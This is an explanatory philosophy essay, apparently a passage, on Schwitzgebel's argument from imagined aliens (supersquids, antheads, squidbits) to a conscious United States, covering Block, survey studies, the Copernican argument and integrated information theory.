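# Schwitzgebel's Sirian supersquids and Antarean antheads: the argument from imagined aliens to conscious nations

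## What does the argument claim, and why does it use imagined aliens?

Group consciousness means a stream of experience that belongs to a group as a whole, in addition to the experiences of its members. Few philosophers believe that any real group has it. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that many philosophers already hold views which imply that the United States probably does. Much of his argument rests on two invented species: the Sirian supersquids, which think with detachable limbs, and the Antarean antheads, whose heads hold ten million insects in place of neurons.

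Schwitzgebel (2014), in the manuscript of the article, means the thesis literally. The United States would be a concrete thing, spread across a continent, with people as some or all of its parts and with experiences of its own. By contrast, when a newspaper reports that a nation is in mourning, readers take it to mean that many citizens are sad. He leaves open whether roads and computers belong to the country's body or to its surroundings. The thesis doesn't require any force or substance beyond people and their dealings with one another. In *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), the book that contains the latest version of the argument, Schwitzgebel grants that everything the country does may reduce to what its people do. But a person's actions may likewise reduce to what her cells do, and materialists don't conclude from this that she has no experiences.

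A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. A person with a toothache is conscious in this sense, and a bowl of chicken soup presumably is not. Materialism is the view that conscious beings consist wholly of material stuff and are conscious because of how that stuff is organised. Schwitzgebel assumes materialism here without defending it. Functionalism, which many materialists also hold, is the view that mental states depend on causal and informational roles, whatever material fills them. A functionalist would count a state in an octopus or a computer as pain if it did everything that pain does in a human.

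Schwitzgebel addresses the argument to materialists in general, though functionalists probably have the hardest time resisting it. He points out that even materialists who identify human consciousness with a particular biological process mostly allow that a strange alien could have experiences of some kind.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rabbits are conscious. Their biology and their nervous systems are a lot like ours.
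2. Naturally evolved aliens that behaved very much as humans do would be conscious, even if they had bodies of a very different build. To deny this would be Earthly chauvinism.
3. Some of these possible aliens have parts that lie scattered in space. So a scattered being can be conscious.
4. A rabbit is conscious without being very intelligent. So a scattered being can be conscious without being very intelligent.
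5. The United States is a scattered being of the relevant sort. It has the types of properties that materialists usually treat as characteristic of conscious beings.

If materialism is true, then, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel uses the aliens to support the steps from humanlike behaviour to minds whose parts are scattered in space. On Earth, the animals that people confidently regard as conscious have neurons packed into a single connected body, so Earthly examples alone can't show whether the connected body matters. A supersquid keeps its intelligence and its unified mind while its detached limbs rove about the sea, and an anthead talks, trades and enjoys Shakespeare with insects in its head in place of neurons. Schwitzgebel describes the antheads joining human schools and companies before he reveals what is in their heads. A reader who judged them conscious and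 then withdraws that judgment needs to explain why the anatomy matters. Schwitzgebel suspects that the reason is often just a prejudice against beings whose parts are visibly separated in space, which he calls contiguism.

Someone could accept that a supersquid has experiences because it writes philosophy, but deny them to any spatially scattered being that is less intelligent than a human. The argument uses rabbits to answer this objection. If rabbits are conscious, the denial looks arbitrary, and the United States only has to match the intelligence of a small mammal.

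The claim that the United States is conscious, however, depends on facts about the country, such as how much information its people exchange and how it responds to threats. A reader can accept that the supersquids and antheads are conscious and still deny that the United States is.

Schwitzgebel calls his claim "conditional and gappy". It is conditional on materialism, and gappy because in places the premises make a conclusion likely or natural without forcing it. He therefore says either that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true, or that this is the most natural conclusion for a materialist to draw. The widest gap is between the claim that some possible scattered beings are conscious and the claim that the United States is. A detailed materialist theory of consciousness could close this gap if someone could apply it to a country. Schwitzgebel looked for such theories,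 but found that few theorists consider group consciousness at all, many confine themselves to humans or vertebrates, and few spell out their view in full. So he argues more loosely, from the features that materialists commonly cite.

### Block's nation of China

The philosopher Ned Block presented the best-known earlier case of this kind in 1978. He imagined the people of China arranged into a communication network that reproduces the functional organisation of a human brain. If functionalism is true, the network should have a mind. Block found it absurd to suppose that the network had experiences, and he took this as a reason to doubt functionalism.

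Some differences between Schwitzgebel's country and Block's help Schwitzgebel's argument, and others hurt it. One that helps is that Block's network is an artificial arrangement, while the United States has a long history of dealing with its land and with other nations. Some philosophers think that history matters to having a mind. Their standard example is Swampman, a perfect copy of a man that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman makes the sound "this swamp is humid", but on their view the sound means nothing, because nothing in his past connects it with swamps or humidity. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States' past does give meaning to its representations and functions to its parts. He draws the same contrast between the United States and the invented groups that William Lycan and D. H. M. Brooks discussed in the 1980s, among them Brooks's "Brain City", whose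 inhabitants mimic the full neuronal structure of a brain.

Block's China has the stronger case on structure, though. Block stipulates that it has the same organisation as a human brain, so a functionalist can hardly deny that it has a mind. The real United States is not a copy of a brain, so the case that it has a mind must rest on much coarser similarities.

Block treats the absurdity of a conscious nation as evidence. Schwitzgebel agrees that a conscious United States would be utterly bizarre, but he gives this little weight because he thinks cosmology and microphysics are bizarre too, and that a sense of strangeness is a poor guide to what exists.

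### What surveys found

Philosophers who appeal to common sense on this point usually rely on their own intuitions, but Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) surveyed other people. They asked participants to rate sentences about a company from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Reuter reports in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, a review of this research, that a sentence saying Acme Corporation intends to release a new product scored 6.3 on average, while one saying it experiences great joy scored 3.7. The gap was wider in a follow-up, where Acme "regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1 and Acme "feels regret" scored 2.8. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people readily attribute intentions to groups but are reluctant to attribute experiences to them.

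Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian (2010) ran a similar study with Americans and with students in Hong Kong. Reuter reports that they replicated the result and also found significant differences between cultures. The gap between ratings for groups and individuals was smaller in Hong Kong. They took this as a sign that the intuition behind Block's example depends partly on culture.

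Later work weakened the original finding. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, noticed that Knobe and Prinz had compared unlike sentences. Their sentences without "feeling" often included what the company's state was about ("upset about the court's recent ruling"), while those with "feeling" left this out ("feeling upset"). Arico tested about sixty people on sentences that varied one element at a time. Adding "feeling" made no significant difference. Adding the context made sentences about groups sound much more natural but did not significantly affect sentences about individuals. Phelan, Arico and Nichols, in *Thinking things and feeling things* (2013), added that people who say a company is upset may simply mean that its members are, and that the same doubt applies to statements about what a company thinks.

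Knobe and Prinz described a chair that a sorceress had given a mind, so that it planned, made requests and complained. Asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, participants gave an average answer of 5.6 out of 7, against 1.8 for Acme Corporation, so an inhuman body was evidently no great obstacle to attributing feelings. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to Study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2009), replied that a company differs from a person in function and behaviour as well as in body, and that participants may have been responding to that difference. If so, ordinary judgement roughly follows behaviour, as Schwitzgebel expects it to with supersquids and antheads. The chair result supports this only weakly, because participants were told from the start that the chair had a mind.

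The surveys concern what people find natural to say, and a person can be happy with "the company regrets its decision" without supposing that the company is conscious. Still, they undercut confident appeals to what everybody finds absurd. Schwitzgebel remarks that the findings are more equivocal than he would have thought.

### Is science fiction evidence?

A scientifically minded reader may object that intuitions about invented creatures, such as supersquids, seem a poor foundation for a serious theory.

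Supersquids, or beings relevantly like them, seem physically possible. Schwitzgebel argues that a general theory of consciousness therefore has to cover them, just as a theory of gravity has to cover planets that no one has seen. As he puts it, "Biology can be provincial, maybe, but not metaphysics." He adds that the universe may be vast or even infinite, in which case it might not be a bad bet that scattered intelligences of some kind actually exist.

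This works well against anyone with a general theory. It has less force against a neuroscientist who claims only to explain consciousness in animals with brains, since she can decline to discuss imagined aliens. But her theory then doesn't cover countries either, so she can't cite it to show that the United States has no experiences. Schwitzgebel makes a similar reply to readers who would rather not speculate about bizarre cases at all. He sympathises with them, but he still wants a best guess about whether people are parts of a larger conscious being, and he sees no better way of reaching one.

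The harder problem is that Schwitzgebel seems to rely on common sense when he attributes experiences to antheads, after telling readers to distrust it when it denies experiences to the United States. He does have a second reason to think the aliens have experiences. Intelligent, self-preserving creatures could arise in countless forms across the universe, and he thinks it would be strange if only those with neurons had experiences. This is also a judgement of plausibility, but it doesn't depend on how likeable the antheads seem.

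### From the draft to the book

Schwitzgebel developed the argument publicly in a series of posts on his blog, *The Splintered Mind*, in February and March 2012. He argued that Daniel Dennett, Fred Dretske, Nicholas Humphrey and Giulio Tononi should, given their own theories, accept that the United States is conscious. All four objected. That June, in the post *New Paper in Draft*, Schwitzgebel (2012) announced a full-length paper. The post mentions "Martian Smartspiders" and "Betelgeusian beeheads", though the Sirians and Antareans already appear in his replies to readers. Some readers asked why he had chosen a nation rather than the whole planet or a regional culture. He answered that the United States does many things as a unit, such as waging war and electing a president, and has reasonably clear borders. He was not committed to that example, and any real group with experiences of its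 own would have worked.

The article appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2015, and a revised version became the second chapter of *The Weirdness of the World*. The argument changed little, but Schwitzgebel moved the question of whether a conscious being can have conscious parts into an appendix of six objections. He also made the chapter the opening example for the thesis that every workable theory of consciousness has bizarre consequences and none deserves much confidence.

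Schwitzgebel ends the chapter with four possible responses. The first is to accept that the United States is probably conscious, even though this conflicts with intuition. The second is to reject materialism because it leads to such conclusions, though Schwitzgebel warns that this won't avoid bizarre results. The third is to remain a materialist and either look for a better theory or defend a known way of avoiding the conclusion, such as denying that rabbits are conscious or that the United States is a concrete thing. The fourth is to give up such theorising. On this view, people and rabbits are obviously conscious, the United States obviously isn't, and the urge to speculate further is more like an illness that needs a cure, as Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested of philosophical theorising.

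The 2012 post lists nearly the same options, but the last is a more moderate scepticism about "a certain style of metaphysics". A sceptic of that kind has no theory left with which to rule out a conscious United States, so only common sense can support the word "obviously". Schwitzgebel calls the book's version of this response horrible. He prefers an "indecisive superposition" of the other three.

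## What do the supersquids and the antheads show?

Schwitzgebel needs an example of a being that readers would confidently call conscious even though its parts are spatially separated. He describes two, which are strange in different ways, so a reader can accept one without accepting the other.

### The supersquids

A Sirian supersquid lives in the ocean of a planet orbiting Sirius. It has a central head and a thousand tentacles, and it is as intelligent, talkative and artistic as a human being. The head holds digestive and reproductive organs, while most of the brain sits in nodes spread among the tentacles. Some animals on Earth also have partly distributed nervous systems. Schwitzgebel mentions octopuses and their relatives, and the garden snail, which has most of its neurons in its posterior tentacles.

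Supersquid nerves are reflective capillaries that carry light, something like optical fibres. Light travels so much faster than the electrochemical signals in human nerves that nodes in distant tentacles can stay closely synchronised. Supersquids report having a unified stream of experience.

The supersquids can also detach their limbs. In Schwitzgebel's evolutionary story, some limbs could at first survive briefly on their own, staying in contact through light transceivers on their surface that matched others on the body. This made the animals better hunters, and natural selection favored further changes. The signals shifted to wavelengths that water and obstacles degrade less, and the limbs began to signal directly to one another instead of through the head. A supersquid can now send any number of limbs roving across the sea with hardly any disruption to its thinking, though this takes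 a lot of energy. Limbs from several animals may mingle, but each animal's signals carry a private signature that keeps its thoughts separate from the others'.

The animal controls its roving limbs continuously, and as closely as it did when they were attached. Light crosses a hundred kilometres of water in under half a millisecond. Detachment therefore changes the distance between the parts but not the speed of the signals, the integration of the whole or the behaviour. Anyone who thinks the supersquid has experiences with its limbs attached, but not once they swim off, has to hold that the gaps themselves end experience.

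A critic might object that a scattered supersquid isn't one thing, any more than a left shoe, the Eiffel Tower and the rings of Saturn are. But the supersquid's limbs think and act together, while nothing connects the shoe to the tower. Schwitzgebel attributes the critic's reluctance to contiguism, a prejudice against scattered things that he compares to racism and speciesism. He suspects it may have roots in the human visual system, especially where an object's parts move along different paths. That might explain the intuition, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong. The comparison between a supersquid with attached limbs and one with roving limbs is a stronger reply to the critic.

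The supersquid example can't show that a being whose parts exchange messages slowly or sparsely would be conscious, because light signals keep the supersquid's mind integrated. Schwitzgebel may also overestimate how far those signals could travel, since seawater on Earth absorbs nearly all visible light within a few hundred metres, but his argument would still work if the parts were only a few metres apart.

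### The antheads

The Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and behave much like people. They think at about a tenth of human speed, so talking with them takes patience. They find tensor calculus easy, as well as the Wason selection task, a rule-testing card puzzle that most humans get wrong. They admire how well humans combine sight with sound.

An Antarean anthead's head and hump contain ten million insects, each a fraction of a millimetre across, with its own sense organs and nervous system. The species descends from ant colonies that lived in symbiosis with a brainless, living hive, which became the anthead's mammoth-like body. The insects vary in size and structure, and some are specialists with their own likes and dislikes. They interact so efficiently that one insect can respond to the effects of a single outgoing nerve impulse in its neighbour. Schwitzgebel sees no reason in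 principle why such a system couldn't compute anything a human brain can.

None of these insects has an inkling of Shakespeare, yet the anthead loves his plays. An understanding of Shakespeare can therefore belong to a whole when no part has any of it. Materialists already accept this about people, since no neuron understands Shakespeare either. The antheads differ in that their parts are animals in their own right, which perceive and move about for themselves. (Some philosophers object to conscious beings with conscious parts, which is a separate matter.)

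There may be small gaps between an anthead's insects, and Schwitzgebel asks whether that matters. At home, the insects sometimes leave the body through the mouth. If the body is too badly injured, they march off to recruit a new one from nutrient tanks, and afterwards the anthead recalls thoughts it had on the way. The march changes more than the spacing between the insects. Schwitzgebel says only that they keep "some cognitive coordination" as they march, so a reader could accept that the assembled anthead is conscious and still wonder whether the marching column is.

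Supersquids are the clearer test of whether consciousness needs neurons, because they have no electrochemical nerves. An anthead may well be full of neurons, since its insects have nervous systems, though those neurons don't form a single network. Antheads are the better test of whether a colony of animals can have a mind.

### Squidbits and the line between animal and group

Schwitzgebel adds the squidbits, the Sirian equivalent of rabbits, to separate consciousness from high intelligence. A squidbit does its thinking in detachable limbs, as a supersquid does, but it has no language and is only about as clever as a rabbit. When a predator chases it, it may eject its thousand limbs in different directions and hide its head. Antares has its own version, the antrabbits.

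People might attribute consciousness to rabbits because rabbits behave in moderately sophisticated ways, or because they resemble humans physiologically. Squidbits also behave in moderately sophisticated ways, and supersquids can point out that squidbits resemble them physiologically. The physiological argument is weaker for human readers because, unlike the behavioural one, it requires them to accept first that supersquids are conscious.

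Schwitzgebel then imagines how squidbits might evolve into something like antheads. The central body shrinks, which makes it easier to hide, and the limbs learn to feed and maintain themselves. Eventually the body does little except produce new limbs, and visiting entomologists from Earth call it a "queen". Later still, the limbs shelter inside brainless, mobile hives that resemble woolly mammoths. An individual has become a colony and then an individual again, with no single step marking the change. On Earth, too, biologists can't easily say how many individuals there are in a coral, a sponge or an aspen forest whose trees share roots.

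If the line between individual and group is this blurred, being a group is a poor reason to deny that something is conscious. But the story doesn't show that every creature along the way is conscious. Supersquid limbs are convincing as parts of one mind because they don't act independently, and the squidbits' limbs become steadily more independent. A gradual change can still turn one kind of thing into another, so somewhere in the middle there may be a thousand simple animals and no larger mind.

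### Denying the premise

The argument assumes that aliens who behave like people have experiences. Even a materialist who identifies human pain with a particular process in neurons can accept this assumption. Perhaps pain as humans feel it requires Earthly neurons, while antheads feel what Schwitzgebel calls "schmain", which plays a similar role but feels very different.

Schwitzgebel considers three firmer ways to resist the argument. One is to say that nobody is conscious, because the concept of consciousness is as defective as that of demonic possession. He replies that he uses the word in a plain sense, which doesn't imply that experience is immaterial or that people know their own minds infallibly. For those who reject even that sense, he is willing to rephrase his claim to say that whatever humans and rabbits have that people mistake for consciousness, supersquids and the United States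 have too. He adds that the best-known philosophers who want to discard everyday psychological concepts still seem to leave room for consciousness in a modest sense. The rephrasing preserves the argument, though someone who thinks nobody is conscious may find its conclusion much less startling.

Another response is that consciousness is very rare, most often because it requires language. On this view, dogs, wild apes and human infants have no experiences at all. Schwitzgebel finds this as bizarre as a conscious nation, and he suspects that it greatly exaggerates the difference between humans and their nearest relatives. Requiring language also doesn't rule out the supersquids and antheads, since they talk. It does rule out the rabbits and squidbits, so a scattered being would need language to be conscious. Schwitzgebel points out that the United States seems to have language, since it threatens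 other countries and issues statements about itself.

The remaining response is that consciousness requires neurons, bundled in the right way and signalling through ion channels. Critics call this neurochauvinism. Its best-known support comes from Block's nation of China and from the philosopher John Searle, who argued that no arrangement of beer cans, wire and windmills could have experiences, however cleverly designed. Neither Block nor Searle strictly requires neurons. Searle allowed that different mechanisms might work if they duplicated the brain's causal powers, but he didn't say which ones would.

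Some philosophers deny that a system of beer cans could be conscious but stop short of insisting on neurons. Schwitzgebel suspects this is because they rely on common sense, by which an intelligent Martian with odd insides would be conscious. They then have to say which feature of neurons matters, in case aliens have it too. According to Schwitzgebel, the only well-developed answers cite things like complex information processing and self-monitoring, which he thinks the United States also has. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on intuition alone, but someone with a theory of why biology matters has more to say in response.

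### Recent defences of biology

Block returned to the question in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, which appeared online in 2025 and in print in 2026. He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the physical mechanism that carries the pattern out. Fragility, for example, is the role of breaking when struck, and its realiser is whatever in the material makes it break. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block argues that theorists who look only at the brain's computations have neglected the serious possibility that the biological mechanisms underneath those computations are necessary for consciousness. An opponent can reply that those mechanisms compute as well, but Block answers that at some lower level there is something that doesn't.

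This is a more serious obstacle for the alien examples than the beer-can example was. An anthead could perform every computation that a human brain performs and still lack the mechanisms that matter for consciousness. But until someone identifies those mechanisms, nobody can say whether a supersquid's light-carrying capillaries or an anthead's ten million insects would have them.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and he challenges the assumption that computation is enough. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical essay on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, notes that he remains open to conscious artificial systems if they are "in some relevant sense alive". Supersquids seem to meet that condition easily,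 since they evolved, they feed, and even their detached limbs keep themselves alive. Antheads probably meet it too, though Seth could ask whether the anthead as a whole is alive or only the hive and its insects. In a commentary on Seth's article, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, life may not be the right criterion for consciousness. Either way, a philosopher can reject conscious computers on Seth's grounds and still accept that both of Schwitzgebel's species are conscious.

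### The Copernican argument

In the original article, Schwitzgebel complained of "un-Copernican neuro-fetishism". The Copernican principle in cosmology is the default assumption that humans don't occupy a special position in the universe. Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober (2026) developed the complaint into a full argument in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, and they define all three by outward behaviour to avoid assuming consciousness from the start. Their argument sets the bar for this sophistication at roughly the human level.

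1. Behaviourally sophisticated beings have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe. That is about once per billion galaxies.
2. If humans were almost the only conscious ones among them, humans would be astonishingly lucky.
3. Without evidence of such luck, people should assume that they aren't special in this way.
4. If some of these beings do lack consciousness, something important should set them apart from the rest.
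5. So people should take any behaviourally sophisticated being to be conscious unless they have a specific reason for doubt.

The fourth step matters because avoiding astonishing luck doesn't require all, or even most, of these beings to be conscious. If one in ten were, humans would be only moderately lucky to be among them. A specific reason for doubt might be that the aliens can't learn flexibly or are made of solid wood. Schwitzgebel and Pober also don't presume that machines built to mimic signs of consciousness are conscious, though they don't conclude that such machines lack it.

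By default, we can presume that supersquids and antheads are conscious without first explaining how light signals or insects could produce experience. This strengthens the case for their consciousness, which had rested largely on how conscious they seem.

One worry about the argument is that everybody is special under some description. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that in poker, any exact sequence of five cards is very improbable, but only some hands, such as a royal flush, call for an explanation. They think being conscious among beings who are not is like holding a royal flush, because consciousness matters so much.

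Another worry concerns the comparison group. Humans plainly are special among things that contain carbon, a group that includes lumps of coal. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that the principle applies only where nobody already has good reason to expect a difference. A follower of Block could say that biology supplies just such a reason. Much then depends on whether facts about Earthly brains count as evidence about alien ones. They seem weak evidence to me­asure the universe by, since every animal that anyone has studied shares one ancestry and one basic chemistry.­

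A sceptical reader might also say that only conscious beings can marvel at being conscious. If every observer has to be conscious, every observer will find itself conscious, and there is no luck to explain. Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that their principle would be useless for deciding whether aliens in general are conscious if observers are defined that way. They therefore count anything that behaves like an observer as an observer. That choice is reasonable, but their conclusion depends on it, and a sceptic can reject it.

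Pober and Schwitzgebel reply to Block directly in a companion manuscript, *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*. In an older thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, and the conclusion is that the person would stay conscious throughout. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with Block and other critics that such chips are probably impossible, because neurons respond to blood flow, diffusing nitric oxide and slow changes inside the cell, and probably only another neuron could copy all of that. So humanlike consciousness may well need humanlike biology, but it doesn't follow that every kind of consciousness does, and the aliens' "schmain" remains possible.

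According to Pober and Schwitzgebel, Block holds that similarity to humans, at the right level of detail, is the only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to anything else. They offer the Copernican principle as another ground. Suppose that a fifth of the thousand or more sophisticated species are conscious. It would be odd if all two hundred or more happened to share Earth's chemistry, given how many other chemistries look workable. For example, life on Earth uses one set of twenty amino acids out of an enormous range of possible sets, and researchers have found thousands of others that also perform well.

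This evidence is mostly about what living things are made of, so it bears only indirectly on the antheads, which are strange because of their organisation and might have quite ordinary chemistry. Pober and Schwitzgebel also expect alien brains to differ in structure, noting that even mollusc neurons often lack the clear division between input and output fibres found in vertebrates. But they admit that this part is speculative, and a mollusc is organised very differently from a mammoth full of ants.

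Both papers extend the argument to simpler creatures. If a million planets in each galaxy eventually produce animals about as sophisticated as Earth's conscious ones, the observable universe will have a quintillion such planets over its lifetime. It would be remarkable if only those with Earth's chemistry had conscious animals. For readers who already grant that rabbits are conscious, the default assumption is then that squidbits are conscious too, as it is for supersquids.

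## Does the United States have what makes the aliens conscious?

Materialists agree that brains are central to consciousness, so Schwitzgebel asks what a brain has that a bowl of chicken soup, made of similar chemicals, lacks. He answers mainly that brains process information in complex ways and coordinate an animal's flexible responses to its surroundings. Materialists often add that brains represent and monitor their own states and have a long history in an environment. He argues that the United States has all these features, apparently to a greater degree than a rabbit does.

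### The view from far away

Schwitzgebel asks readers to look at the country as a planet-sized alien might, as one diffuse thing that eats bananas and has touched the Moon. It maintains itself through the work of its people: farmers grow food for those who don't farm, truckers transport it, importers bring in materials from outside, and doctors and soldiers protect the population. It also comes from a line of things that reproduce by splitting, since it broke away from Great Britain and nearly split again in the 1860s. He doesn't need the biological comparison to be exact, because he sees no reason why only organisms should be conscious. For example, people who used technology to live much longer and stopped having children would presumably still have experiences.

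The country also pursues goals and responds to threats. When al-Qaeda struck New York, the public and many branches of government responded. The CIA found Osama bin Laden, and the United States killed him. Its army moves around mountains in its way. Schwitzgebel asks whether there is less information, coordination or intelligence in all this than in a hamster.

The United States also monitors itself. The Pentagon keeps watch on the army and on itself, the Census Bureau counts the residents, and the State Department announces the country's position on foreign affairs. The country can easily report some of its internal states, such as the unemployment rate, but not others, such as the number of foreign spies in the CIA. People, too, can report only some of their own states.

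Hardly anyone would dispute these facts. A sceptic can accept them all and still say that the soldiers saw the mountain, the analysts found bin Laden, and no mind beyond theirs was involved.

### Counting connections

Perhaps people exchange too little information to form a mind. Schwitzgebel answers with a rough calculation:

- A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
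- The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. That makes 3 × 10¹⁶ cells, and 1/300 of them is again 10¹⁴.

Schwitzgebel uses the eye because most Americans spend most of their time looking at things that people have made or arranged. He counts 1/300 of this visual stimulation as information exchanged between people.

The first total is the number of links between neurons, while the second is the number of receiving cells, whatever is at the other end. Someone who looks at a wall that a stranger painted years ago adds to the second total, although nothing goes back to the painter. The cells in each eye also pass on much less than their number suggests, since only about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Counting fibres instead of cells cuts the country's total to 10¹². The fraction 1/300, which happens to make the totals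 equal, is an assumption rather than a measurement.

Still, consciousness presumably doesn't require as many connections as a human brain has. Schwitzgebel points out that a mouse has fewer than 10⁸ neurons. At a thousand connections per neuron, its brain would have fewer than 10¹¹. The United States has more than 10¹¹ connections even on the stricter count.

He also estimates that if 1/300 of the population is watching internet video at one megabit per second, about a million people are together receiving 10¹² bits per second. But this flow is mostly one-way too, and people who watch the same video receive copies of the same bits.

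The calculation fairly answers anyone who thinks too little information moves through a country for it to be a candidate for consciousness. But it leaves out how that movement is organised, which Schwitzgebel grants is important. He says a huge computer download wouldn't be conscious at any speed, so the information presumably has to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour. He offers the country's wars, spies and censuses as examples of such behaviour.

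### No reports of experience

Readers accept that supersquids and antheads are conscious largely because these aliens talk about their experiences as people do. Supersquid philosophers write about emotions and dreams, and an anthead describes how it feels to be without a body. United States officials issue threats and statistics, and Congress may pass a resolution about what Americans love, but no department reports what it is like to be the country. If one did, the obvious explanation would be that the report was an official's idea rather than the country's.

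Rabbits don't report their experiences, and neither do squidbits, their counterparts on Sirius. In the book, Schwitzgebel concludes that a scattered being can be conscious without any "linguistic reports of consciousness". This answers anyone who thinks consciousness requires such reports, but it doesn't settle what should count as evidence of consciousness without them.

The case for rabbits and squidbits then rests on their behaviour and their physical resemblance to beings that talk. Nobody knows of a talking being built like a nation. The anthead comes closest, since its parts are also animals, but its insects respond to one another's single nerve impulses, while Americans mostly exchange words and pictures.

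The remaining evidence that the United States is conscious is its behaviour, so a reader who believes rabbits are conscious mainly because of their brains can accept that all the aliens are conscious and deny that the country is. This is harder for a reader who judges by behaviour, because the country seems to respond to threats at least as flexibly as a rabbit does.

### Speed and wording

Schwitzgebel emailed prominent materialists to ask whether the United States might be conscious and, if not, why not. In his blog post *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014), he reports that about half of those who replied didn't rule it out. Others raised objections, and he found another in the published work of the philosopher Andy Clark.

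Clark argued in 2009 that consciousness probably stays inside the head, even if some thinking extends beyond it, because conscious experience may require separate groups of neurons to synchronize to within a few milliseconds. If every conscious being had to meet this requirement, the United States would not be conscious. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to cross the country, and people take far longer to reply to each other.

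Supersquids keep this kind of synchrony, so Schwitzgebel turns to other imaginary beings. He imagines people who turn out to think by very fast steps taken one after another, with no synchrony, and planet-sized aliens who think as we do but with delays of hours between the parts of their minds. He sees no good reason to deny that either would be conscious. This is persuasive against the claim that all conscious beings must think at some minimum speed. But readers accept the slow aliens as conscious, like the supersquids, because they act like people. The slow aliens therefore help answer an objection to the United States being conscious, but they add no evidence that it is.

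List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, mentions a different problem for theories based on synchrony. During a generalised seizure, neurons fire intensely and in step, yet the patient loses consciousness. So synchrony isn't enough for consciousness, but it might still be necessary, and the objection to the United States being conscious requires only that.

Daniel Dennett suggested that calling the United States conscious is more misleading than false. The country's behaviour is limited compared with a person's and its organisation is radically different, so the word leads people to imagine something far too human. Schwitzgebel replies that the country probably does more things than any individual does, and that consciousness shouldn't depend on fine details of organisation if antheads can have it. He also thinks people can use the word with restraint. They can say that an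 angry United States could enforce an embargo but couldn't feel blood rush to its head, without claiming to know what enforcing an embargo feels like.

The last reply is the best, but the more human features Schwitzgebel removes from the country's supposed anger, the less anyone can say about what he is attributing to it. His claim that the country has some experience still has a definite meaning, at least for those who think there is always a fact about whether a being has experiences.

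### Where the thinking happens

David Chalmers, a prominent critic of materialism, suggested, without endorsing it, the objection that the country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with an anthead whose hump contains two tiny people in constant conversation instead of ten million insects. The creature might behave very intelligently, but the two people would do nearly all the thinking. It seems natural to say that each of them has a stream of experience and that the anthead has none of its own.

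Schwitzgebel argues that a critic who excludes the United States on this ground must defend two bold claims. One is that none of the country's relevant abilities arise largely from relations between people. That claim is risky because market prices may be a counterexample. They emerge from trades among many people, and often no single trader could have worked them out.

The critic must also claim that no conscious being could have the relevant abilities mainly because of its subsystems. Schwitzgebel doubts this because a rabbit's visual system may do most of the processing needed to spot a snake before it passes the result to the rest of the animal. Some theories of human consciousness similarly describe specialised subsystems that compete to broadcast their results to all the others, and perhaps Americans compete for influence over the country in much the same way.

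The rabbit example is less decisive than it looks, because the visual system's own abilities come from relations among neurons. Whether an ability comes from the parts or from their relations depends on what one counts as a part. The critic also faces this problem, and needs a reason to count people rather than, say, neurons or government departments. John Gregg, commenting on the post, thought that functionalists have no principled way to separate the processing within citizens from the processing between them. He agreed that there is probably much less integration between people than within a brain, but considered this a difference of degree and asked how narrow the bottleneck between people must be to rule out consciousness.

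Schwitzgebel adds that two occupants talking to each other are very different from 300 million people exchanging massive amounts of information. He is again relying on quantity, so it matters how much of that exchange consists of people looking at walls and watching the same videos.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory is one way to make the bottleneck precise. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who developed it, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another. He calls the measure of this dependence Φ (phi). In *Why Tononi Should Think That the United States Is Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2012) argued that, on this theory, the country should have a stream of experience at least as rich as a small mammal's. He soon added that the argument applied to Tononi's view through at least 2009, and that it would need substantial revision to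 account for Tononi's later changes.

The philosopher Christian List uses the theory to argue the opposite. He accepts that firms, courts and states can be group agents, meaning organised groups that have goals and beliefs in the functional sense and act on them, but he thinks their Φ is very low.

Two switches can show how Φ works. Each is on or off, and both update at every tick of a clock. We can measure how much the first switch depends on the second by fixing the first's current setting, choosing the second's at random, and seeing how uncertain the first's next setting is.

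- If each switch simply flips itself, the first switch's next setting is certain, whatever the second is doing. The same is true the other way round, so Φ = 0.
- If each switch copies the other, the first switch's next setting is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit. The second switch's is too. On the simplified definition that List uses, Φ is the sum, two bits.

With more switches, there are many ways to divide the system in two. Φ is the sum for the division across which the two sides depend on each other least, after an adjustment for the size of the smaller side. If a thousand switches form a ring and each copies its left-hand neighbour, a cut into two halves breaks only two links, so Φ is still two bits. A system can therefore be large and active and have a low Φ, so List can reject Schwitzgebel's conclusion without disputing that people in the country exchange a great deal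 of information. He thinks Schwitzgebel is using a looser notion of integration.

Findings about the brain give this approach some support. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but, as far as anyone knows, doesn't produce consciousness, and the theory's supporters attribute the difference to the cortex's higher integration. Researchers have also stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse. In conscious people the response is widespread and varied, but as consciousness fades it becomes either local or widespread and uniform.

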